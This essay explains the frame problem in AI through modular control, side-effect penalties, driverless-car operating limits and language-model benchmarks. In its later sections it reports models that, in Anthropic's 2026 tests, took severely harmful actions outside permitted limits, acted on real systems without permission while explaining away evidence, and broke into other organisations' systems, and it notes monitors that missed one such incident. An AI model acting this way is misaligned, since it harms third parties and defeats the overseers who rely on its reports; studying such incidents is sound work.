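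In *Experience-Based Identification and Control via Higher-Level Learning And Context Discernment*, Lendaris (2006) describes using reinforcement learning to train an agent to choose among controllers it already has for related contexts. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a controller for one task. The agent first notices that the context has changed, then seeks information about what has changed, which Lendaris calls *context discernment*, and finally selects a controller. For example, a robot whose trolley starts pulling to the left might push it gently in different directions to find out whether a wheel has jammed or the load has shifted. Lendaris wanted more knowledge to make an agent faster, as experience does for people, whereas in rule-based systems it usually slows processing.

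In the early experiments, the agents had complete prior knowledge of the system they were monitoring. *Higher-level Application of Adaptive Dynamic Programming/Reinforcement Learning* (Lendaris, 2011) relaxed this assumption, using small neural networks to represent families of related systems. The trained agents still performed well with a lot of noise and when their models were slightly wrong.

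This is evidence that an agent can learn how to identify its context, which neither MOSAIC nor COIN does. MOSAIC's modules only respond to errors as they occur, while Lendaris's agent can look for the most informative ones. But this isn't evidence that the frame problem is solved, because the designers provided the controllers and the contexts were variations on a known kind of system. An agent that can distinguish a jammed wheel from a shifted load has no reason to check for a bomb on the trolley unless somebody has included bombs among the things that could change.

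### Broadcasting to every module

A selector can also fail by putting one module in charge when the task needs information from several. The tea module needs the information that the milk is out of date, but that information may be in the shopping module. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, address this with an architecture in which many specialised processes run at the same time and compete to put information into a *global workspace*. The system broadcasts the winning information to all the processes, which can then respond to it, and the competition starts again.

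Shanahan and Baars give the example of an inkblot that looks like an elephant. In their architecture, a process specialised for elephant shapes responds to the blot directly, and its result enters the workspace. No part of the system has to ask whether the blot is a face, then whether it is a butterfly, and so on. A central thinker would have to do this, much as Dennett's robot R2D1 went through irrelevant implications one by one.

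Brain imaging provides some support for broadcasting. In one experiment that Shanahan and Baars describe, words that people saw without awareness activated only the areas for visual words, while words they saw consciously also activated areas much further forward in the brain. This is evidence that information can become widely available, but not that the most relevant information gets chosen, which is the step that matters for the frame problem. Shanahan and Baars suggest in a footnote that one way to build the system is to have each process rate its own relevance and a central mechanism select the one with the highest rating. This leaves open how a process could rate itself correctly. The process for use-by dates, for example, would have to give itself a high rating when the robot was about to pour milk and a low one when it was moving an unopened carton.

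Shanahan and Baars examine this question most fully for analogies, where useful information can come from an apparently unrelated subject. The frame problem arises when the system retrieves candidates from memory, before it compares them in detail. One program they discuss, ARCS, takes time proportional to n²m⁴ in the worst case on an ordinary computer, where n is the number of stored situations and m is the size of the largest. With m fixed, going from 100 memories to a million would multiply the time by 100 million. Shanahan and Baars accept that this gives their proposal only modest support. ARCS also finds its first candidates by using similarities in meaning that a programmer coded in advance. Another program, MAC/FAC, chooses a few candidates with a quick, crude filter and then compares them carefully. This is a sensible way to save time, but the program never carefully compares a candidate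 that the filter wrongly rejects.

The global workspace therefore explains how a large number of modules can contribute without a central system that searches everything, but it assumes that their ratings already reflect relevance. In MOSAIC, by contrast, a module's rating depends on how well its predictions match what happens. A workspace could do something similar by lowering a module's future ratings whenever its contributions turned out to be useless. Those ratings would be learned from experience, so they would be least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

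### Talking to oneself

Carruthers, who thinks that modules make quick thinking possible, proposes that people combine their modules' results in language. The process is a cycle:

1. Specialised modules for people, animals, physical objects and so on each produce a thought.
2. The language module turns these thoughts into sentences and combines them.
3. The person "hears" the combined sentence as inner speech.
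4. The language module interprets the sentence, as it would if somebody else had said it, and makes its contents available to all the other modules.

For example, one module might produce "The toy is in the corner with the long wall on the left" and another "The toy is by the blue wall". Because both sentences refer to the same toy and wall, the language module can insert "blue" into the first to get "The toy is in the corner with the long blue wall on the left". No single module had to deal with both shape and colour. Carruthers cites evidence that inner speech activates brain areas for both producing and understanding language, as the cycle requires. The proposal differs from Baars's workspace in that language both distributes information and, through its grammar, joins results from different modules.

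This could plausibly explain how information crosses module boundaries. But grammar places almost no limit on which sentences the language module could combine. It could combine "The milk is two days old" with "The teapot is blue" as easily as with "I am about to pour the milk", and only the second combination would help someone avoid spoiling the tea. Inner speech makes relevant information useful once something has brought it up, but it doesn't explain why the right sentence comes up. Stephens, who is sympathetic to Carruthers, has a related worry about Carruthers's 2006 book *The Architecture of the Mind*. The book relies on context to explain how people retrieve the right memories, and critics could call this circular, since finding the context was the original problem. Stephens looks for a way out in the rules of thumb that people use to work out what a speaker means.

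### Reusing old models by analogy

Each proposal so far selects from modules that the agent already has. Nagy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Analogy making as amortised model construction*, suggest that people instead build a small model for each new situation, using parts of models that worked before. They compare this to designing a robot vacuum cleaner. The engineer gives the robot a simplified model with obstacles, dirt and a charging dock, and leaves out ringing phones. A person has to be both the engineer and the robot, so the costs of building the model and of planning with it come out of one budget:

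choose the model whose plan earns the most reward in the real world, provided that cost of building + cost of planning ≤ the person's capacity

Reusing an existing model reduces both demands. In their example, a parent tells a child with a first email account that the password is like a key. The child already has a model of keys and doors, and can match "locked" to "logged out" and turning the key to clicking the login button. The child can then infer that a similar-looking password probably won't work, and that it is important to keep the real one from other people.

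Nagy and colleagues describe an analogy as a mapping between two models. Let f convert states of the old model into states of the new one, and let g convert the actions. If actions have certain results, the analogy preserves the effects of actions when

f(result of action a in state s) = result of action g(a) in state f(s)

In an exact analogy, turning the key and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then clicking the button, and the rewards are also preserved. When both conditions hold throughout, the best policy for the old model is also the best for the new one. Most analogies hold only in part. For example, people can still log in after sharing a password, but they can't open a door after giving away their only key. Nagy and colleagues therefore require the conditions to hold only for the relevant states and actions. This makes the definition depend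 on relevance again, because the child has to know which part of the analogy to trust.

The parent in the example also supplies the analogy. Without help, the child would have to search a library of earlier models, and Nagy and colleagues say no one has yet found a flexible way to do this with a manageable amount of computation. Their paper is a theoretical sketch without experiments, but it suggests where modules could come from. An agent can keep the parts of its models that prove useful in many situations and gradually remove details that don't carry over. A model of a door key might become a model of anything that gives access only to the person who has it.

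Nagy and colleagues also acknowledge that reusing such a module is risky, because it contains "an approximate solution to the frame problem" for its original context, which may not work elsewhere. For example, a child may have learned from hundreds of chairs that chairs are for sitting on. A chair on a pedestal in a museum has all the features that identify it as a chair, but the pedestal makes that module the wrong one to use. Nagy and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn such relations between modules separately. They leave open how the agent should balance reusing familiar models against building new ones when no clear analogy applies.

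## What happens when effects cross a module's boundary or no module fits?

A robot can put the right module in charge and still cause trouble, because one module's actions may change something that another module depends on. Suppose the tea-making module leaves a wet teabag on the counter, and the post-sorting module then puts a letter on top of it. Both modules did their jobs correctly, but the post-sorting module has no variable for wet patches because there weren't any when the robot learned to sort post.

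### Strong and weak links

Herbert Simon, who imagined the two watchmakers, also described when we can safely treat a system's parts separately. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the links inside its parts are much stronger than the links between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, divided by thick walls into rooms and by thin partitions into cubicles within each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature evens out within each room in hours but takes days to even out between rooms.

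Suppose the temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every half hour, and the difference between two rooms halves every day. After three hours, less than 2% of the difference between the cubicles remains, compared with 92% of the difference between the rooms. We can therefore ignore the other rooms when predicting a cubicle's temperature this afternoon. To predict it next week, we need to take them into account, but one thermometer in each room is enough. Simon's general result is that each part behaves almost independently over a short period, and over a long one depends on the others only through summaries such as averages.

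For a robot, this would mean the tea module could run for a few minutes at a time without input from the cleaning module, and would then need only a brief report, such as that the counter is wet.

Separate parts are also much easier to learn about. In another of Simon's examples, a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A blind search would have to try about half of the 100^10 combinations, or fifty billion billion. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a thief needs only about 50 tries per dial, or 500 altogether. If two of the dials click only when both are correct, that pair alone takes about 5,000 tries, ten times as many as all ten dials took before. Similarly, a single strong link between two modules can make an agent's learning much slower.

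Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were a tiny fraction of conceivable systems but common in nature, where few things are linked about equally strongly to everything else. He made an exception for consumers in an economy, because their spending affects almost every industry. A household has similar exceptions, since its residents and its electricity supply can each change the context for every module at once.

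*Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that Simon's account neglects non-linear effects, in which a small difference in causes can make a large difference to the outcome. The electricity supply also illustrates this objection. Suppose the kettle, the oven and a heater share a circuit that can carry 30 amps, and each draws 12. Any two of them draw 24 amps and don't noticeably affect each other. When the robot switches on the third, the total reaches 36 amps and all three lose power. A robot that measured how the appliances affect each other during normal use, with no more than two running, could therefore conclude that they were independent, and could predict their behavior correctly for years until all three ran at once.

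A designer who tested every module alone and then tested every pair would also miss the problem with the circuit. Ten modules make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and twenty make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If each pair has an independent 1% chance of interacting harmfully, a robot with ten modules has a 36% chance of containing at least one harmful pair, and a robot with twenty has an 85% chance.

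A designer can shorten the list by comparing footprints. The modules for watering the garden and folding the laundry probably share no state variables, whereas the tea and post modules both use the counter. The designer can then focus testing on the overlaps. But if no module has a variable for electric current, comparing footprints won't reveal that the kettle and the oven are on the same circuit.

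### Laws that nobody wrote

In a logical theory of actions, every rule is written down, so unintended interactions ought to be easier to find. Herzig and Varzinczak (2018), in *Metatheory of actions*, show how even four short rules can go wrong:

- If a turkey is walking, it is alive.
- Teasing a turkey makes it walk.
- It is always possible to tease a turkey.
- It is impossible to tease a dead turkey.

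The last two rules imply that the turkey is never dead, although nobody wrote this as a rule and each rule looks reasonable alone. Checking the theory for contradictions doesn't reveal the mistake, because all the rules can be true together if turkeys live forever.

Without the fourth rule, the theory implies that the turkey can never die. Teasing the turkey makes it walk, so it must be alive afterwards. The theory also assumes that teasing can't bring anything to life, so the turkey must have been alive beforehand. Since it is always possible to tease the turkey, it must always be alive. This false conclusion depends on the same assumption that solved the narrow frame problem, that an action changes only what its description lists.

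Something similar could happen between a robot's modules. One designer writes a rule that the robot can always switch on the kettle. Another, working on safety, writes that it is impossible to switch on an empty kettle. Together these rules imply that the kettle is never empty, so a robot that uses both has no reason to check for water.

Herzig and Varzinczak propose that general laws about the world, such as the one about walking turkeys, may have consequences for actions, but laws about actions must not imply new general laws. Laws about one action must also not imply laws about another. They call a theory *modular* if it meets these and a few related requirements, and they provide an algorithm that finds the unwritten general laws.

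The algorithm compares each rule that guarantees an action is possible with every combination of rules about that action's effects and obstacles. An action with 10 such rules has 1,023 combinations, and one with 20 has more than a million. Herzig and Varzinczak expect most actions to have few rules in practice, but warn that the number of consequences to examine is harder to control. *On Action Theory Change* shows that a designer has to make a theory modular at most once, however often the theory changes later.

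The algorithm can find an unwritten law but can't tell whether it is true, so someone who knows the subject has to judge. The law that the turkey is immortal is false, and the designer could remove it by specifying that only a living turkey can be teased, or that teasing makes only living turkeys walk. In another of Herzig and Varzinczak's examples, the rules for moving along a line of numbers imply that nothing can be at two numbers at once. That law is true, so the designer should add it. Herzig and Varzinczak concede that nobody would make such silly errors in examples this small, but argue that in realistic applications no designer can foresee everything the rules imply.

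A learning agent may have no written rules to compare, and usually discovers an interaction by encountering it. *On Action Theory Change* describes an agent that believes buying a coffee never stops other people from using the machine. While the agent is queuing, the customer ahead buys a coffee and the machine stops working, perhaps because it has run out of powder. The agent has to change its beliefs about what buying does, as well as about this machine. But it learned about the side effect only because it was next in the queue, and would have missed it if it had bought the last coffee itself and walked away.

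### Goals that leave things out

An agent can also predict a side effect correctly and cause it anyway, because a reward that covers only one aspect of the world makes the agent indifferent to all the others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way.

Suppose the household robot earns 10 points for fetching a cup and loses 1 point for each second it takes. The direct movement takes four seconds and knocks a phone off the shelf, while reaching around the phone takes six. The robot therefore scores 6 points if it breaks the phone and 4 if it spares it. It will choose the direct movement even if its world model predicts the fall and the cracked screen, because the reward does not depend on the phone's condition.

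The designer could subtract 20 points for breaking a phone, but would then have to do the same for vases, glasses, the cat and so on. This is much like writing frame axioms, except that the designer lists what the robot *should* leave alone rather than what it will. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that such preferences are easy to forget because the world usually satisfies them already. People think to ask for tea, but not for their phone to stay unbroken, because it already is.

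A more general remedy is to penalise change itself:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (number of state variables that differ from what they would have been if the robot had done nothing)

The designer chooses λ, the size of the penalty for each change. Suppose λ is 3 and breaking the phone changes both its position and its condition. The direct movement then changes three variables, including the cup's position, and scores 6 − 9 = −3. Reaching around the phone changes only the cup's position and scores 4 − 3 = 1. The robot now avoids the phone without having been told anything about phones.

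Penalties of this kind can backfire. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the unbroken vase counts as a change. After collecting its reward, the agent can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which researchers call *offsetting*.

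Krakovna and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, rather than with having done nothing from the start. The vase is then safe, because leaving it alone after the rescue carries no penalty. However, some offsetting is desirable. If the robot has lit a gas ring to boil water, doing nothing would leave the gas burning, so the robot is penalized for switching it off.

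A more basic difficulty is that the penalty depends on which variables are listed. If the phone isn't among them, breaking it adds no penalty. If the list includes the positions of 50 crumbs, wiping the table is penalized far more than breaking the phone. To give important variables more weight, the designer would need to know which changes matter, and this is again the question of relevance.

Shah and colleagues suggest getting some of this information from the state of the world. If people have been using a room for months and a vase in the middle of the floor is still intact, they have probably been taking care not to break it. The robot can infer that the vase matters without asking anyone. This works less well for a phone that somebody put on the shelf a minute ago. The algorithm also needs to know how people's actions would have changed the room, so it relies on the kind of world model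 that is hard to learn.

Recent tests suggest that training has reduced such indifference in some agents without removing it. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported on an exercise that its language models could not complete within the permitted limits. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action outside those limits in roughly 80% of trials, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The harm was a means to the goal, whereas the broken phone was an accident, but in both cases the agent put its task ahead of everything else. Anthropic was unsure how far these rates apply outside the laboratory, since the exercise was artificial and nobody could actually be harmed.

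### Driverless cars and operating limits

The phone and the gas ring cause trouble in a kitchen the robot otherwise knows well. An agent may also meet a situation that none of its modules fits. Designers often try to prevent this by restricting where and when the agent can operate.

Driverless cars are the most familiar example. Engineers call the conditions a car can handle, such as certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather, its *operational design domain*. This domain serves the same purpose for a whole car as the list of contexts does for a module. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to specify the domain and certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The maker of an ordinary driverless car must first test it for at least 50,000 miles throughout the domain, and must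 usually drive another 25,000 test miles before changing the permitted conditions. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, the department can also impose its own limits on places, speeds, weather or the number of vehicles when public safety requires them.

In familiar conditions, such cars can do very well. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for comparable human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 841 fewer injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. An independent study of about 50 million miles, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

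These averages combine many contexts. In Waymo's data, the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. The human figures also exclude freeways. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) similarly cautioned that the cars in an earlier version of the data had driven only on urban roads the company had already mapped. The 82% figure is therefore strong evidence only about city streets.

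Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. The following May, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. The company paused freeway rides and, after more than a dozen such incidents, recalled nearly 4,000 cars for a software update (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

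The department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, mainly because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, even after the earlier corrections, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

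A closure can fill a previously safe lane with workers without changing the car's map. Limits on where a car may drive are fairly easy to enforce because the car can usually determine its location, but limits that depend on current conditions are harder because the car has to detect that something has changed. It could fail to detect the cones, or detect them and misinterpret what they require, and these mistakes would need different corrections. In either case, the November closure was foreseeable, since Waymo had recalled its cars over the same problem in June.

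These incidents are evidence about the limits of context, not about modular design, because a single large network could drive into a closure just as easily, and a modular car could have a module for closures. They also show that people can contain a failure by restricting the contexts in which a car drives, even when the car can't do this itself. Withdrawing the cars from freeways removed the dangerous situations and left the city service running. This remedy was crude because it also stopped rides on freeways without construction, but nobody had to work out exactly what had gone wrong.

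Evidence about a context can also go out of date when the agent changes. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software are constantly changing, so a car may differ from the ones that drove many of the recorded miles. The same applies to any module that keeps learning. If a module is retrained after three hundred successful lifts, those lifts may be weaker evidence of how it will perform.

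### When the agent has the wrong context

The cars had no reliable description of the closures they entered. An agent can also have a description that is clear but false. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents from security tests of its language models. The testers had told the models that they were working in a simulation, but a setup mistake gave the models access to real systems, which they acted on without permission.

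Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept referring to their surroundings as simulated. It later concluded that this was too generous, because the models had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to complete their tasks.

Some confidence in the testers' description was reasonable, but a simple calculation shows how much evidence should have overcome it. Suppose an agent initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to its surroundings being real. It then notices several independent clues, each five times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. The probability should rise to about 11% after three clues, which is high enough to justify stopping before a harmful action, and to about 76% after five. But if the agent explains away most of each clue and treats it as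 only 1.2 times as likely in the real world, the probability after five clues is still only 0.25%, so small distortions in interpreting each clue can preserve a false belief about the context almost indefinitely.

One of Anthropic's experiments found a distortion of this kind. Researchers showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from its incident, without what had come before. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the task. Unlike the agent in Dreyfus's regress, which can't settle on a context, the model already had one and interpreted each new feature to fit it.

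But a mistaken context only partly explains this model's behaviour. When the researchers changed the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. At several points, it had responded to signs that the systems were real by noting that its next step would work either way. This was correct for the task, just as lifting a cup works equally well with or without a phone leaning on it. But whether the systems were real mattered to the people who would suffer the consequences.

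One of the other models spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that they were an elaborate copy. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but usually carried on when researchers reran the episode. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It misjudged what it was allowed to do, which is also part of the context. It became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that it didn't have permission.

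Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been cut off from the outside world as intended. Such a barrier works regardless of what the agent believes, but it can fail, as it did in these tests, and it also prevents the agent from doing any useful work on the other side.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

An agent that can't rely on barriers might try to detect situations its modules can't handle. A detector can measure how far the present situation is from those in training, or how badly every module predicts what is happening. COIN does something similar when it creates a new context for a surprising force. Once the robot detects such a situation, it could slow down or hand over control before an unsuitable module does any damage.

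The cost is false alarms. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a robot's actions takes place in an unfamiliar context, and its detector catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm in 1% of familiar contexts. In 100,000 actions, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar context | 95 | 5 |
| Familiar context | 999 | 98,901 |

More than nine in ten alarms are false. The designer could make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the situations it should catch. The five it already misses may be the worst, since a context is especially dangerous when it looks ordinary.

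A detector that responds only to unfamiliarity would flag a harmless cup with a new pattern, but it could miss the trouble caused by a familiar phone leaning on a familiar cup. To raise an alarm for the phone but not the pattern, it has to distinguish which differences matter. This is slightly easier than a module's job, because the detector only has to recognise that something relevant may have changed, not work out what to do about it. The agent can still respond wrongly after recognising the context, as a car might at a road closure.

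### Acting so as to limit the damage

An agent could prefer actions that it can undo instead of trying to recognise every new context. A robot that puts a cup on the wrong shelf can move it back, but if it throws the cup away, it may not be able to retrieve it. The robot can therefore accept a higher risk of error when choosing a shelf and require more evidence before throwing a cup away.

This makes the robot slower and sometimes useless. Cutting bread, cracking an egg and posting a letter are all irreversible, and a household would not want a robot that avoided them. The robot also needs a world model to tell which actions are reversible, and that model can have the same gaps as its modules. The robot can put a cup back where it was, so lifting one looks safe, but putting it back won't repair the phone. Waiting can be irreversible too, because a robot that does nothing while a pan is on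 fire can't undo the damage afterward.

Frequent checks catch some mistakes before they grow, but the agent has to interpret what it finds. The model that tested its surroundings at length still reached the wrong conclusion. A second system can make the same mistake if it relies on the first one's account. Anthropic tested monitors that read a record of a model's work to look for sabotage and recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. These monitors would have caught the other incidents, and some other kinds of monitor caught the Mythos 5 incident.

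The experiment with separate copies suggests a better check, in which a fresh copy of the agent examines the evidence without the history of the task. This takes extra computation and withholds information that is sometimes essential. A fresh copy that sees an empty kettle on a hot stove may raise an alarm because it doesn't know the robot is about to fill it. A disagreement between the fresh copy and the original agent would still be a useful reason to pause, even if neither is reliable enough to settle the matter.

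### Stopping to ask

If an agent pauses, it can ask somebody what to do. A simple rule is to ask whenever

probability of harm × cost of the harm > cost of asking

If the robot thinks there is a 1% chance of breaking a $500 phone, the expected loss is $5, so it is worth taking ten seconds of its owner's time to ask. But the rule depends on the agent's probability estimate, which is likely to be wrong in an unfamiliar context. An agent that has never considered phones won't ask about them at all.

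The number of questions also depends on the number of agents. With the detector in the table, a robot that performs 100 actions a day would ask about one question a day, which most households could tolerate. A taxi service whose cars asked for help on the same proportion of 500,000 weekly rides would have to answer about 5,500 questions a week, many of them urgent. Waymo already has remote staff who can help when its cars run into difficulty, so a practical system can leave part of the broad frame problem to people. Reimer gave this remote help as a reason not to call the cars fully autonomous. Remote staff may also misjudge a road closure, because they see the road only through the car's cameras.

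Stopping has to be safe and possible. A robot in a kitchen can usually put down the cup and wait, but a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new hazard, so its designers have to give it a safe place to stop and a way to get there. An agent working on a computer also needs a way to quit its task. In one incident that Anthropic examined, an early version of a model tried to abandon its task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into other organisations' systems.

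## Do large general-purpose models need modules?

Many of the difficulties so far come from dividing an agent into parts. Something has to choose the right part, and effects spread from one part to another. A large language model seems to avoid both problems. It is a single network trained on a huge amount of text, and it answers questions about teacups or tax law without anyone switching modules. If a user tells it there is a spoon in the cup and asks what happens when the robot lifts the cup, its answer will normally include the spoon and leave out the teapot, although nobody gave it a rule about spoons. If one network can do this in every context, the modular proposal may be unnecessary.

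### Attention as learned relevance

Most language models are *transformers*, networks built around a mechanism called *attention*. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that attention gives each word a weighted mixture of information from the other words, with weights that reflect relevance in context. The network computes a score for each pair of words and converts the scores into shares:

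share of word j = exp(score of j) ÷ (the sum of exp(score) over all the words)

For example, the scores for the word "it" in "the robot lifted the cup with the spoon in it" might be 4 for "cup", 2 for "spoon" and 0 for each of the other eight words, including "it" itself. "Cup" would then get 78% of the weight, "spoon" 11% and each of the others about 1%. Training, not a programmer, sets these scores by adjusting the network so that they help it predict the next word, so relevance here means usefulness for prediction.

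Standard attention compares every pair of words in its input, without first ruling any out as irrelevant. An input of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, and each layer of the network compares them many times. Dennett's robot R2D1 also went through everything, but it had to deduce each implication before it could label it irrelevant. An attention score takes only a short multiplication, and modern chips do enormous numbers of these at once, so attention still has to make every comparison but can make them quickly.

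Attention can select only from what is in the input. If a phone is leaning against the far side of the cup, hidden from the robot's camera, attention can't select it. The network's weights also store knowledge from training, perhaps including the fact that people prop phones against cups, but something in the input has to activate that knowledge.

Stored knowledge can also hide a gap in the input. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes puzzles in which a model has to work out the rules of a language from a few translated examples. When researchers removed examples that were essential to the solution, the models rarely declined to answer and often answered correctly anyway, probably by drawing on what they already knew. A robot that fills gaps in the same way might describe a typical kitchen instead of the one it is in.

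Long inputs may cause a further problem, because the shares must add up to 100%. Suppose one relevant word scores 10 and all the others score 0. Among 1,000 irrelevant words, the relevant one gets a 96% share, but among 100,000 it gets only 18%. A network can compensate by learning larger differences in score, so this example doesn't prove that it must fail on long inputs.

### Sorting facts and tracking effects

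Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested 13 models directly on the broad frame problem. The prompt gave the model the role of a city guide and listed ten facts, including a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment and mimosa in bloom. The model had to say which facts affected the route to the library, then revise the route to account for a closed path and an extra trip to a museum.

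Each model answered five times, for a maximum of 60 points. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 and GPT-4o 47.0, while the small open models scored between 0 and 28. These results come from one task by one researcher, and GPT-4o marked all the answers, including its own. The task also left out the hardest part of the problem, which is coming up with the relevant facts. The robot R1 failed because it never considered the bomb, whereas Oka's prompt listed every fact for the model to sort.

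*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could work out the results of up to 19 actions in eight simple worlds, such as one where a robot stacks blocks. When GPT-4o had to list the effects of the latest action, it was right 82.5% of the time after one action and 76.6% after 19. Its score for listing an object's properties, which requires keeping track of more than the latest effects, fell further, from 88.5% to 67.4%. All the models also tended to make more errors about facts that never change, such as which places are connected, as the sequences got longer. The narrow frame problem also concerns what actions leave unchanged, but the difficulty there is how to state these non-effects, whereas the models failed to keep track of them.

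Indirect effects were much harder. Under rules the researchers added, a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it, and "stable" if it is clear and on the table. GPT-4o answered none of the open-ended questions about such effects correctly, and often failed to mention the effects. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, got 18.4% right, which works out to 7 of 38.

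One result favours specialisation. Handa and colleagues gave a small model extra training on the same eight worlds. It beat GPT-4o by about four points on the questions without indirect effects, but did worse on open-ended questions about the longest sequences.

### The car wash

The models in both of those tests are now outdated. In February 2026 a new test spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a company tried 53 models and found only five that answered correctly every time.

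*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) connects this mistake to McCarthy and Hayes's original problem, because the question omits the car's location. The missing premise, that walking to the car wash leaves the car at home, is a frame axiom. A language model surely has this information, but it must also identify it as relevant when the question draws attention to the distance.

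A correct answer doesn't show that it has, because a model might recommend driving out of general caution. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the right answer. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, turns something too heavy to carry into something one can carry easily. They measured

selectivity = P(cautious choice when it is needed) − P(cautious choice when it is not)

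A model that always makes the cautious choice gets every question of the first kind right, but its selectivity is 0.

| | Cautious choice when needed | Cautious choice when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

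The best of the ten models did about as well as people, though the human score is slightly inflated because the researchers kept only pairs on which most raters agreed. Even so, this is strong evidence that a general model without hand-made modules can respond to a change in what is relevant. When the stronger models made mistakes, they usually applied a requirement that wasn't there. The main exception was car-wash questions, in which an object has to be at the destination. Models still often missed that requirement.

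Li and colleagues also tested the requirement's effect on seven models with public weights. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with a trip to a coffee shop. A model that treated the car as essential would favour driving at every distance. All seven favoured walking less as the distance grew, as they did for the coffee shop, and the requirement only shifted them somewhat towards driving overall. Six recommended walking until the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The models therefore treated the requirement as one consideration among several, although it should have determined the answer.

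Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 harder tasks, each full of distracting numbers and impossible for an everyday reason, such as having to carry water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. These rates don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected tasks that had already caused failures.

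Some models noticed the obstacle and carried on anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 44.0% of the tasks. In such cases, a model could often supply the missing common sense when Wu and colleagues asked about it without the original task. This is close to what Dennett meant by a walking encyclopedia, which has knowledge but doesn't use it when acting.

Wu and colleagues found that short additional instructions greatly reduced the failures, but Li and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about such repairs. One of Li and colleagues' prompts raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on questions with a hidden requirement but didn't improve its selectivity on the paired questions. Wu and colleagues' benchmark contains only impossible tasks, so it can't show whether a prompt helps a model tell impossible tasks from possible ones or just makes it more likely to treat any task as impossible.

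More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that when irrelevant material closely resembled the question, reasoning models wrote more and were less accurate. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) finds that, when given pictures, models trained to reason mentioned irrelevant details more often than the models they were built from, especially in wrong answers.

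### When the surroundings grow

A car-wash question is one sentence long, but an agent at work may have to read thousands of emails and records. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept the instructions for 15 office tasks the same while increasing the amount of material around them. In one task, the agent had to find final exam details on a course website and in emails, and enter them in a spreadsheet. The table shows how often each model finished a task correctly. A token is a word or part of a word.

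| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

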